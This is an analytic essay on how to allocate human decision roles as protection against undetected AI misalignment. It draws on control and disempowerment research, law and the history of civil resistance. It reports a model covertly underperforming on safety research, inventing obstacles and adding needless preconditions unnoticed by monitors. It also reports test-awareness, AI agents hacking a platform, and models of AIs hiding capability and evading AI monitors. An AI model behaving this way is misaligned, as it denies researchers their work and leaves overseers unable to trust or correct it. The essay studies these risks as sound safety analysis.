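# Keeping Humans in a Few Critical Roles or Throughout Society as Protection Against Misaligned AI

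## What keeping humans in decisions is meant to protect against

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people keep the power to approve, refuse, stop or undo what an AI system does. Its advocates usually defend it on grounds of fairness, legal accountability or respect for the people a decision affects. Another argument concerns safety. If an AI system has harmful aims that nobody has detected, people who still hold decision power might be able to limit the damage. Because human attention is scarce, somebody has to choose which decisions people will oversee. One option is to focus on a few decisions that could do enormous damage, such as releasing new AI models or using weapons. Another is to keep people involved in decisions, including ordinary ones, throughout the economy, government and culture.

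### Undetected misalignment

Developers train a modern AI system on data and feedback rather than writing its aims directly, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Sometimes the cause is a training goal that only approximates the intended one. In an experiment the report cites, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but were right no more often than before. Sometimes the system learns a different goal from the intended one. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both aims, getting the coin and going to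 that spot, had produced the same behaviour during training, so nobody watching could have told which one the agent had learned.

Undetected misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and testing does not reveal it. Tests can miss it partly because no developer can put a model in every situation it might meet, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which according to Bengio and colleagues means that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until a model is in use. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Awareness of a test does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models that reason a good deal about the test itself respected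 warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It also found that better test scores still tended to go with better conduct in use. Test results are therefore informative, but nobody knows how well they predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

A case that OpenAI published in November 2026 shows how automated monitors can miss a problem with a model. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, some of the company's researchers complained in August that GPT-6 Astra behaved oddly when they gave it safety research. It added needless preconditions, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project stalled for days until it was switched to another model. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like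 safety research and the other like capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16% in the other. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's automated monitors had raised no flag in most of the original sessions. Transformer, an AI news site, had reported in September that OpenAI thought it would probably fail to catch the model if it underperformed covertly.

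OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing the research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it cannot rule out motives missing from the model's recorded reasoning, so the case neither proves nor excludes hidden hostile aims. A leading model still departed from its developer's intentions without triggering the monitors, and the problem went undetected until people noticed it during ordinary work.

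### Why human decision power could limit the harm

There is a reason to keep people in some decisions even if human agency has no value in itself and only results matter. An official's aims did not come from the training run that shaped the AI, so if that run went wrong, the fault may not have affected the official. Anthropic relies on this reasoning in its guidance for its model Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces: imperfect training might give a model harmful values and corrupt its own reasoning, so people should keep enough control to limit the damage and correct course.

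Keeping humans in decisions is a hedge against misaligned AI. It requires only that people sometimes make different mistakes from the AI and have enough power for the difference to matter. They don't have to be wiser than the AI. If the AI is aligned, the hedge provides no benefit but still costs money, like fire insurance in a year without a fire.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a small mathematical model to show the role of power. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI reaches full output only if people receive enough to sustain their labour and institutions; otherwise it produces a fraction θ of that output, where θ measures its independence. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up less than 1 − θ of the resources to keep them cooperating, because beyond that point it does better alone. Under Mohseni's formula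 for human welfare, people need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI, where *s* is the factor by which AI has raised the productivity of resources in human hands. If *s* = 4, they need a quarter, and an uncaring AI has reason to grant it while θ is below three quarters, provided a quarter is also enough to sustain their labour and institutions. Once the AI no longer needs people (θ = 1), it has reason to grant a quarter only if people could otherwise deprive it of more than a quarter of its potential output.

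Mohseni says humans have leverage over an AI when it needs something they can withhold or stands to lose something they can take away. A post with the power to refuse or halt gives its holder such leverage. The model does not represent individual posts, so it cannot rank ways of distributing them. It also assumes, without deriving it, that leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable. If that is right, human decision power protects only for a time and cannot replace alignment. Mohseni also finds that where AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while somebody reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Possible enforcers include monitors, developers who retire a model and customers who abandon it. This bears on the choice between strategies because developers are concentrated in a few places, while customers are spread throughout society.

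### What a person in a role can do

A country that is automating its ministries, firms and armed forces might run one AI model, or close relatives of it, in all three. The welfare ministry might use it to rank applications for aid, banks to grant loans, the army to propose targets, and a national laboratory to build its successor. The pieces of this example already exist. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself.

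A human decision role is a position whose holder can actually approve, refuse, halt or reverse an action. These four abilities matter for protection, and different people often hold them.

*Refusing* means withholding an approval that an action needs to go ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

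*Noticing* means forming a justified suspicion that something is wrong. People need contact with the work to do this, but they don't need authority, as the researchers who grew impatient with Astra showed.

*Halting* means stopping a process already under way. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

*Reversing* means restoring what the process has changed. The welfare ministry can reinstate a family it wrongly removed from benefits, but the army cannot undo a strike. Reversal also requires working alternatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. For example, if the ministry has dismissed everyone who knew the files, it can switch the model off but cannot then pay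 benefits.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile alert to be false and did not pass it up the chain of command. He both noticed the problem and refused to go along with it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that he had a single alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. In the automating country, a case worker may notice that rejections are piling up in one district but have no power to stop them, while the minister who could stop them never sees a case file.

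A person's role in a decision is real if they have the information, time and authority to choose differently, and if their choice changes what happens. Someone who merely signs off, such as an operator who must approve a thousand targets in a day, has a nominal role.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook contrary evidence, can by itself turn a person's real role in a decision into a nominal one, even if the rules stay the same. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this bias as a recognised core problem in international talks on military AI.

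### Three strategies

The country cannot have a person approve every action an AI takes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that when an AI agent plans and acts over a long task, the way it works makes approving each step impossible. Some actions must therefore go unchecked, and the strategies differ over which ones.

The concentrated strategy keeps humans in a small number of critical roles, which are those that decide on actions whose harm would be very large or irreversible, and automates most other decisions. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that help identify these roles: the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, the resources it can act through, and its permissions. In the example, the critical roles would cover weapons release, the security of the data centres, emergency control of the power grid, the largest budget transfers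 and the laboratory's decision to deploy a new model. Deciding an aid application would not be a critical role, because a single wrongful rejection, however grave for the family, is limited and correctable. European Union law does, however, class AI that assesses eligibility for public assistance as high-risk.

Two existing proposals sort decisions by the harm a bad output could do in each use. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the degree of human involvement to the risk of the use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would give AI full autonomy over routine work such as data entry but leave final decisions on surgical robots and autonomous weapons to people. A system with hidden aims might prefer to work through the decisions rated as harmless.

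The broad strategy keeps humans in decisions across the economy, government and culture, including ordinary ones. Case workers still decide applications, loan officers still make loans, and junior officers still judge orders. Mckernon and Shovelain's *Keep humans in the loop* lists the kinds of people who restrain a social system from inside, including customers, workers who object to harm, managers, voters, regulators and family members. They worry more about destructive competition than about hidden aims, but the same people would also obstruct a misaligned system, including one that contributed to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence without a single dramatic act. Mckernon and Shovelain would automate isolated posts before those that connect many people.

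The shared-authority strategy keeps humans in few decisions but requires many separate people or bodies to take part in each. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) includes a rule that more than one party must agree to commit automated forces among its safeguards for them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes collective control over the development and use of AI, partly to reduce unilateral decisions. In the example, the laboratory could deploy a new model only if its board, a regulator and a large citizens' panel all agreed.

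Two choices are involved here, and the phrase "a few critical roles" tends to merge them.

| | Few people take part in each decision | Many people take part in each decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep few decisions** | Concentrated strategy: one commander can refuse an autonomous strike | Shared-authority strategy: commander, minister and parliamentary panel must all consent to the strike |
| **Humans keep many decisions** | Broad strategy in its usual form: one case worker decides each aid application | Broad strategy with panels: several people decide each aid application, at a cost few ministries could bear |

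In a hypothetical example, the country has 12,000 people for this purpose and 40 critical decisions. Under the broad strategy, each person decides alone in one of 12,000 posts. Under shared authority, each of the 40 decisions has 300 people whose consent counts. Under the concentrated strategy, there are 40 decision-makers, and the country can either give each of them 299 advisers, who can notice a problem but cannot refuse consent, or release the other 11,960 people for different work. The Institute for National Strategic Studies would also place people at different stages of a single decision, from framing the question to carrying out the decision, which fits any cell of the table. The institute's position concerns military command, and the institute does not test it against the alternatives.

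### Protection, cost and failure

Protection is the reduction in expected harm from undetected misalignment that human involvement brings:

protection = expected harm without the human roles − expected harm with them

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the country's model has hidden harmful aims and that acting on them would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected harm is 20 units, and human roles that prevent half of it provide 10 units of protection. Nobody can estimate the probability with any confidence, but it scales the protection of all three strategies equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking by protection alone. It does affect whether a more protective strategy is worth its greater drawbacks.

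The drawbacks of keeping humans in decisions are wages, lost output, delay, and the mistakes people make where an aligned machine would have been right. Delay can be dangerous, and Kandikatla and Radeljić, who favour oversight, warn that human review may slow urgent medical decisions. Fairness and dignity may be excellent reasons to keep a case worker, but they do not count here as protection against misaligned AI.

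A single point of failure is one person, system or office whose error, corruption or capture is enough to defeat the whole protection. Torges describes the extreme case of an automated army, where one hack, one insider planning a coup or one misaligned system could subvert a decisive share of the force. The 40 critical posts in the example could contain many such points or none, depending on how their checks combine.

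Having many people check decisions does not by itself remove the danger, because the same thing can mislead or disable several checks at once. This is called a common-cause failure. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) notes that AI errors are correlated across cases in a way that individual human slips are not. If all 12,000 case workers and loan officers rely on the same model to summarise their files, one flaw in the summaries can mislead them all.

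### The state of the evidence

No published study appears to compare these strategies directly. The closest work is on how to allocate a fixed amount of human checking. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns which of many tasks the AI is least reliable on and assigns human validators to them. Its tests use synthetic data and a survey answered by simulated respondents. The method assumes that checking a task reveals how reliable the AI is on it, which would be false for an AI that behaves well only when someone is checking. *When Should Humans Step In?* examines which parts of an AI assessment an expert should review. Its experiments cover submissions to two years of one machine-learning conference, and they use a statistical predictor in place of human decision-makers because the researchers could not recruit enough people.

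Making the comparison therefore means drawing on neighbouring fields. Work on AI risk is relevant to where a misaligned system would do harm, and reliability engineering deals with how checks combine and fail together. Military command offers experience with small groups that control overwhelming force, and the study of political power covers what happens to people whose cooperation is no longer needed.

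## The case for keeping humans in a few critical roles

The argument for the concentrated strategy starts from the fact that some decisions can do far more harm than others. If a system with hidden aims corrupts a loan decision, the bank can usually correct it. Launching a strike, releasing a model that every ministry will then run on, or giving an AI the administrator passwords of a data centre could do more damage in an hour than a decade of bad loans, and that damage might be impossible to undo.

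Competent human attention is also scarce. Suppose AI systems in the automating country make 600 million decisions a year, and its 12,000 overseers work 1,700 hours each, or about 20 million hours in total. If reading the file on a decision properly takes an hour, they can read about one file in thirty. If they have to approve every file, they have about two minutes for each.

The third premise is that people who check too much, too quickly, begin to approve by habit. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in cluttered images, a laboratory version of baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Judging a loan file is a different task, but someone who has approved 500 outputs without finding a fault will probably expect the next one to be fine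 too. The concentrated strategy has this problem as well, since attempts to misuse a weapons system would be much rarer than bad loans. A commander with few decisions has time to study each one, but may never have seen such an attempt before.

If the premises hold, human effort should go where a single error would do the most harm, provided that people there can still change the outcome. An officer with three seconds to stop a missile, for example, has almost no ability to affect the outcome, despite the high stakes. The argument also requires someone to identify the critical decisions in advance, and whether anyone can do this is disputed.

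### What people could stop in four domains

The clearest candidates are in AI development, security, military command and the allocation of large resources.

A misaligned AI that helps build its successor could pass on its aims or weaken the tests the successor has to pass. People can stop a training run, refuse a release or forbid an AI to make certain changes. But they do less and less of the underlying work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The people who approve releases there therefore depend on code written mostly by AI.

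The person who decides on a release may also get misleading test results. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI does better by appearing weak, even if its aims are good. This holds when highly capable AIs are not too common and the AI can expect to gain more than it loses by hiding its capability. Test scores then no longer distinguish strong systems from weak ones, so Mohseni advises against halting an AI because of its capability alone.

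In security, an AI that controls passwords, logs and network rules could copy itself elsewhere, take more computing power and delete the evidence. OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. People are too slow to follow such an attack step by step, but they can decide beforehand which machines an AI may reach, refuse it new passwords, and disconnect a data centre when something looks wrong.

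Mohseni's model quantifies the risk of handing this work to AI monitors. Suppose AI variants spread faster when they keep more resources for themselves. Aligned variants leave people a share *a* of the resources, and misaligned variants leave nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned variants spread whenever the expected penalty, σ*q*, is less than *a*. When the monitors come from the same AI population, *q* falls as misalignment spreads among them. For example, let *a* be 0.2, σ be 0.8 and *q* start at 0.5. The expected penalty starts at 0.4, twice *a*, but falls to 0.2 once half the population is misaligned. Past that point, the misaligned variants take over. Human monitors do not become misaligned in this way, although a capable AI might still deceive them.

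A misaligned system in military command would gain force that it could use against anyone trying to switch it off. If an attack requires a person's authorisation, that person can refuse. The idea of reserving this decision for humans is well established. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it was central to United Nations talks by the following year. The phrase still has no universally accepted definition. On the chapter's own account, the person must understand how the system reaches its decisions and be able to intervene effectively. An officer who does not understand the system may be able to stop a strike, but has no good way of telling which strikes to stop.

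A misaligned system would need money, electricity, chips and land to stop depending on people. An AI that drafts the national budget could steer electricity towards data centres, or award contracts to firms run by copies of itself. A finance minister can block a large transfer, freeze an account and often recover the money later, so mistakes with money are easier to correct than mistakes in the army. The threshold for review is hard to set, because if people check every transfer above ten million, the system can make a thousand transfers of nine million.

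### Leverage and chokepoints

Mohseni's bargaining model gives a more formal reason to care about control of a few things. In the model, people receive a share *x* of resources, and *m* is the minimum share that keeps human labour and institutions going. If people get at least *m*, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*), where κ is its capability. If the AI keeps everything, it produces only κθ, where θ is its independence from people.

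That is why an AI that cares nothing for people cooperates only while *x* is below 1 − θ. People, for their part, need more than some share *h* to be better off than they were before AI. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(*m*, *h*)

The AI's capability, κ, doesn't affect its choice, because it multiplies both options equally. The exchange ends when the AI becomes independent enough of people. If people need a quarter of the resources to match their former position, but two fifths to keep their institutions going, exchange can work only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.6.

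People may not get a good deal even if one exists. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, they receive either the minimum that keeps them working or what they would have if cooperation broke down, whichever is better for them. Suppose that *m* is a tenth, that AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, and that a breakdown would cost people half their pre-AI welfare. Under Mohseni's formula, they then end up with about half their pre-AI welfare, even if the AI cannot function without them.

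So far the model treats people as a single party. Mohseni then divides them into groups and finds that leverage requires a chokepoint, meaning control over something the AI cannot get elsewhere. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Mohseni concludes that controlling chips and data centres does preserve leverage over AI, but only for whoever controls them.

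The theorem concerns bargaining over resources, so applying it to human decision roles takes an extra step. If that step is sound, 12,000 loan officers have little leverage over a system that can go from one to the next, while the only laboratory able to deploy a new model has a great deal. Having few decision-makers is not enough, since three laboratories competing to release similar models are in the same position as the loan officers. Mohseni points out that a coalition of many suppliers can be a chokepoint if it acts as one. The result therefore supports guarding whatever the AI cannot bypass, which may or may not mean relying on a few people.

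Chokepoints also protect people unequally, so keeping humans in only a few critical roles could protect the people in those roles but not everyone else. In a computed example, a small elite that controls what the AI depends on stays above its pre-AI position until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not care about the elite at all. The rest of the population, assumed to have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, needs a highly aligned AI much earlier. Its welfare then depends on how the elite treats it.

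Mohseni's assumption that human leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable also counts against the concentrated strategy. AI that can do all human work, with robots to run its supply chain, would no longer need people. The damage people can threaten would also matter less, since losing ten units of output is a 10% loss for an AI that produces 100 and a 1% loss for one that produces 1,000. The assumption could be wrong, for instance if new tasks for people keep appearing.

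If the model is right, some roles should keep their leverage longer than others. Workers lose theirs when machines can do their jobs. An official who can cut the power to a data centre has leverage because the AI would lose output, and in the model this is the only kind of leverage left once the AI is independent. Mohseni recommends preserving it and using the extra time to bind AI to future terms. This supports keeping humans in critical roles with the power to halt AI, rather than in roles that only contribute work.

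### The dispute of November 2026 over ceding decisions to AI

The leaders of the largest AI companies have argued in public about which decisions should stay human. Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) on 25 November 2026. Citing unnamed sources, the report describes a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases. Proponents compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people ought to use if the cars are safer than human drivers.

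Mills linked the view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei had favoured handing decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake, and in a 2024 essay he had suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources. Mills also noted that Amodei expected people to want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

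Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea". Even if autocracy made better decisions than democracy, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and the same applies to rule by AI. He was more open to letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thought would save many lives. But he also thought that AI building the next AI might need limits, that some deployments might have to slow or stop to protect jobs, and that people may not be able to trust an AI's work on alignment research.

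This resembles the concentrated strategy, but Amodei's main reason for keeping government human is legitimacy, which would apply equally if AI were perfectly aligned. He separates governance from tasks, and misalignment is a concern only for the tasks. These include building a successor model, which is one of the most dangerous things a misaligned AI could do. Keeping governance human while automating every task would therefore leave a critical role without a human in it.

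Amodei did not propose a list of roles to reserve for people. As The Straits Times noted, he also did not say where the limit on AI building AI should lie. He denied holding the view that Mills described, but did not discuss whether his colleagues hold it. In the full post, he defended his earlier remark that democracies might someday need fully autonomous weapons, although the newspaper reported that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. He wrote that he had put Anthropic's future at risk by refusing to let its existing models be used for such weapons. He did not explain his February remark about life-critical cases.

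Most of his rivals' statements came before the post. Sam Altman of OpenAI said earlier in November that losing all "agency and control and voice" was a terrible sales pitch, even in exchange for a cure for cancer. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged an audience at Harvard to reject what he called a silent consensus in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share the intuition that this is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good.

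Amodei accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as Anthropic's. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Elon Musk reposted the statement with the comment "Interesting."

In these remarks, none of his rivals names a specific decision they would withhold from AI, so it is hard to tell how far the executives disagree. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record but thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects more fundamentally that a legitimate democratic process would begin with the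 question of whether to build such AI at all. On that view, company executives already hold the most critical role without a mandate from voters, because they decide whether to build it.

### Two laws that reserve decisions by their stakes

The United States has long kept some government work away from private contractors. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Federal procurement rules have listed commanding military forces, conducting foreign relations, controlling prosecutions and setting budget policy as examples. Contractors may still gather information and offer advice. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office warns agencies against letting a contractor do so much of the preparation that the official's decision is effectively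 made in advance. An official who signs whatever an AI recommends presents the same problem, though these rules were written with companies in mind. The rules also don't cover a private laboratory's decision about whether to release a model.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve every decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

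These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the start date for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act's high-risk list is based on danger to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so it differs from the four domains above. It includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and the safety of power grids. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its high-risk list does not mention AI that builds other AI. Article 14 will therefore require human oversight of welfare decisions but not in these last two areas, which are among those where a misaligned system could do the most harm.

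### Whether the people who remain could still judge

A serious objection to the concentrated strategy is that people who make only the rare, difficult decisions may lose the experience they need to make them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators acquire and keep their skill through routine work, but automation takes over that work and leaves them to step in when something unusual happens. She observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned running it by hand, which their successors will not have.

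There is some evidence that people can lose skills when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports results from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool that points out growths. Before the clinics introduced the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop.

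Some skills seem to last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Even those who seldom practised could still control the aircraft by hand, but the pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is discouraging for AI oversight, because an overseer's job is much more like noticing a faulty instrument than like steering.

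Defenders of the strategy can reply that training and exercises maintain skill, and that a country with only a few posts to fill can train the people in them very well. Airlines regularly send pilots back to the simulator. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and shows who is missing things. The automating country could do the same by planting a sabotaged model among the candidates for release, or a false target list among the real ones. Planted cases would also help counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely see.

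The reply works best for faults that the trainers can imagine. Bainbridge noted that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, and undetected misalignment may well be one. Exercises are also better at preserving judgement than creating it. A general or a chief engineer learns the work over many years in junior posts, and the concentrated strategy would automate most of those. To have competent people for its 40 critical decisions in thirty years, the country would have to keep people in many ordinary jobs to train them, which would use up part of the saving that made the strategy attractive.

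## The case for keeping humans in decisions throughout society

The broad strategy would keep people in the ordinary jobs that the concentrated strategy automates. One reason is to train future overseers, but the main argument is that it would help people keep their political power. A government that needs millions of people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders has to take some account of what they want, whereas one that relies on machines might not.

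### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Position*, the paper that developed the idea of gradual disempowerment. They argue that as AI takes over the work of the economy, the state and culture, people lose influence over all three, even if no AI seizes power or wants it.

The argument starts from the claim that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to run. Firms need workers who are healthy and willing to work, states need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a culture needs living people to pass it on. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

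As AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more of the work, leaders depend less on people. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a careers charity's summary of the argument, notes that the leaders who adopt AI first don't feel any loss of power. They do well, and their competitors copy them. Suppose a country's treasury collects 70% of its revenue from wages and from what workers buy. If a fifth of the workers strike, it loses 14% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. Once automation has cut that 70% share to 10%, a strike by a fifth of the workers costs it 2%.

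The deliberate controls weaken next. Elections may still happen, but voters who have nothing to withhold find it harder to make a government act on the result. Losses in one area also cause losses in others. Firms that profit from automation can lobby for laws that permit more of it, and AI-written media can make the change seem normal, so people have trouble using the state to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent, and might even end in human extinction if people could no longer get the resources they need to live.

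If they are right, officials in a few top posts would not be enough. A country might keep people in charge of its 40 critical decisions and automate everything else. Its finance minister could still block a transfer, but she would have less reason to block one that harms the public, because the public could no longer cause her much trouble. She would also have to work through automated ministries. 80,000 Hours describes officials who discover that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them, and company boards that overrule their AI and see the share price collapse. The minister may also never get a decision to veto, because automating one benefits office or one newsroom looks too harmless to trigger a review.

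Much of this could happen with AI that does what its users ask. The argument also applies to undetected misalignment, because an AI with hidden aims would face less resistance in a society that no longer depended on human cooperation.

The nearest real cases are rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or gas revenue and need little from taxpayers. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* called them a rare concrete example in an otherwise abstract argument. The evidence from these states is mixed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on resources made them more authoritarian. Norway was a settled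 democracy before it found oil and still is. Oil states still need police, soldiers and clerks, so none of them shows what would happen if a government could replace those workers too.

### Disputes over the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" The argument by Kulveit and colleagues assumes only that systems respond to people to some degree, not that people fully control them. But *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that their framework relies on present systems being responsive enough to correct themselves, and that if this is wrong, their conclusions and proposals should be reconsidered. The objection also applies to the broad strategy, because legally protecting a job from automation won't give it influence it doesn't already have.

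*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that a small group of humans becoming very powerful is more likely than everyone losing power. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own capital. They could pay AI to invest for them, and their spending would still shape what culture gets made. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. They also support handing control to AI once it is aligned, which is close to the view Mills reported from inside Anthropic.

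These replies are weaker when nobody knows whether the AI is aligned. An owner who gets all their investments, news and legal advice from an AI with hidden aims may be rich in name only, and the economic argument in the notes does not cover sabotage by misaligned AI. If only a small group of humans held power, everyone else would also depend on that group, as people depend on the elite in Mohseni's model.

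A slow decline in human influence gives people time to study the problem and respond as it appears, perhaps with help from AI, if they have kept the means to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. On that definition, the broad strategy can work without preserving every job, as long as people keep enough working knowledge and authority to change the arrangement later.

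In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička made a more general criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the decline and leave out the people who would fight it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike, demanding rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers, and he expects different countries to take different paths. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. His argument gives reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and strikes work best while employers still need the strikers.

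### Withdrawing cooperation

The American political scientist Gene Sharp set out a general theory of such resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers have no power of their own but get it from officials who carry out orders, specialists who maintain equipment, workers who produce goods and police who punish the disobedient. If enough of these people stop cooperating, the orders have no effect. A misaligned AI that governed through human staff would be vulnerable in the same way, and less vulnerable once it had replaced them.

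In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) tested part of this theory on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns reached their goals in 53% of cases, and the mainly violent ones in 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth attributed the gap to participation, arguing that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and wider support, and are more likely to make the opponent's own supporters and security forces change sides.

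Later work has weakened the statistical case. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the regressions from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. The most complete model covers 134 campaigns and adjusts for the number of participants and other factors. It estimates nonviolence's advantage at 0.43, with a standard error of 0.68, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage. The book marks this result as highly significant because nonviolence and the number of participants are significant when taken together.

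Dworschak also suspects that the data leave out failed peaceful campaigns, because a movement that collapses early without bloodshed rarely makes international news. Fabrice Lehoucq had earlier listed 13 missing campaigns in South America, 11 of them nonviolent, and only three of those 11 had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main findings. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found further problems, including results that the book misreports in favour of civil resistance, but they report no evidence that peaceful methods backfire.

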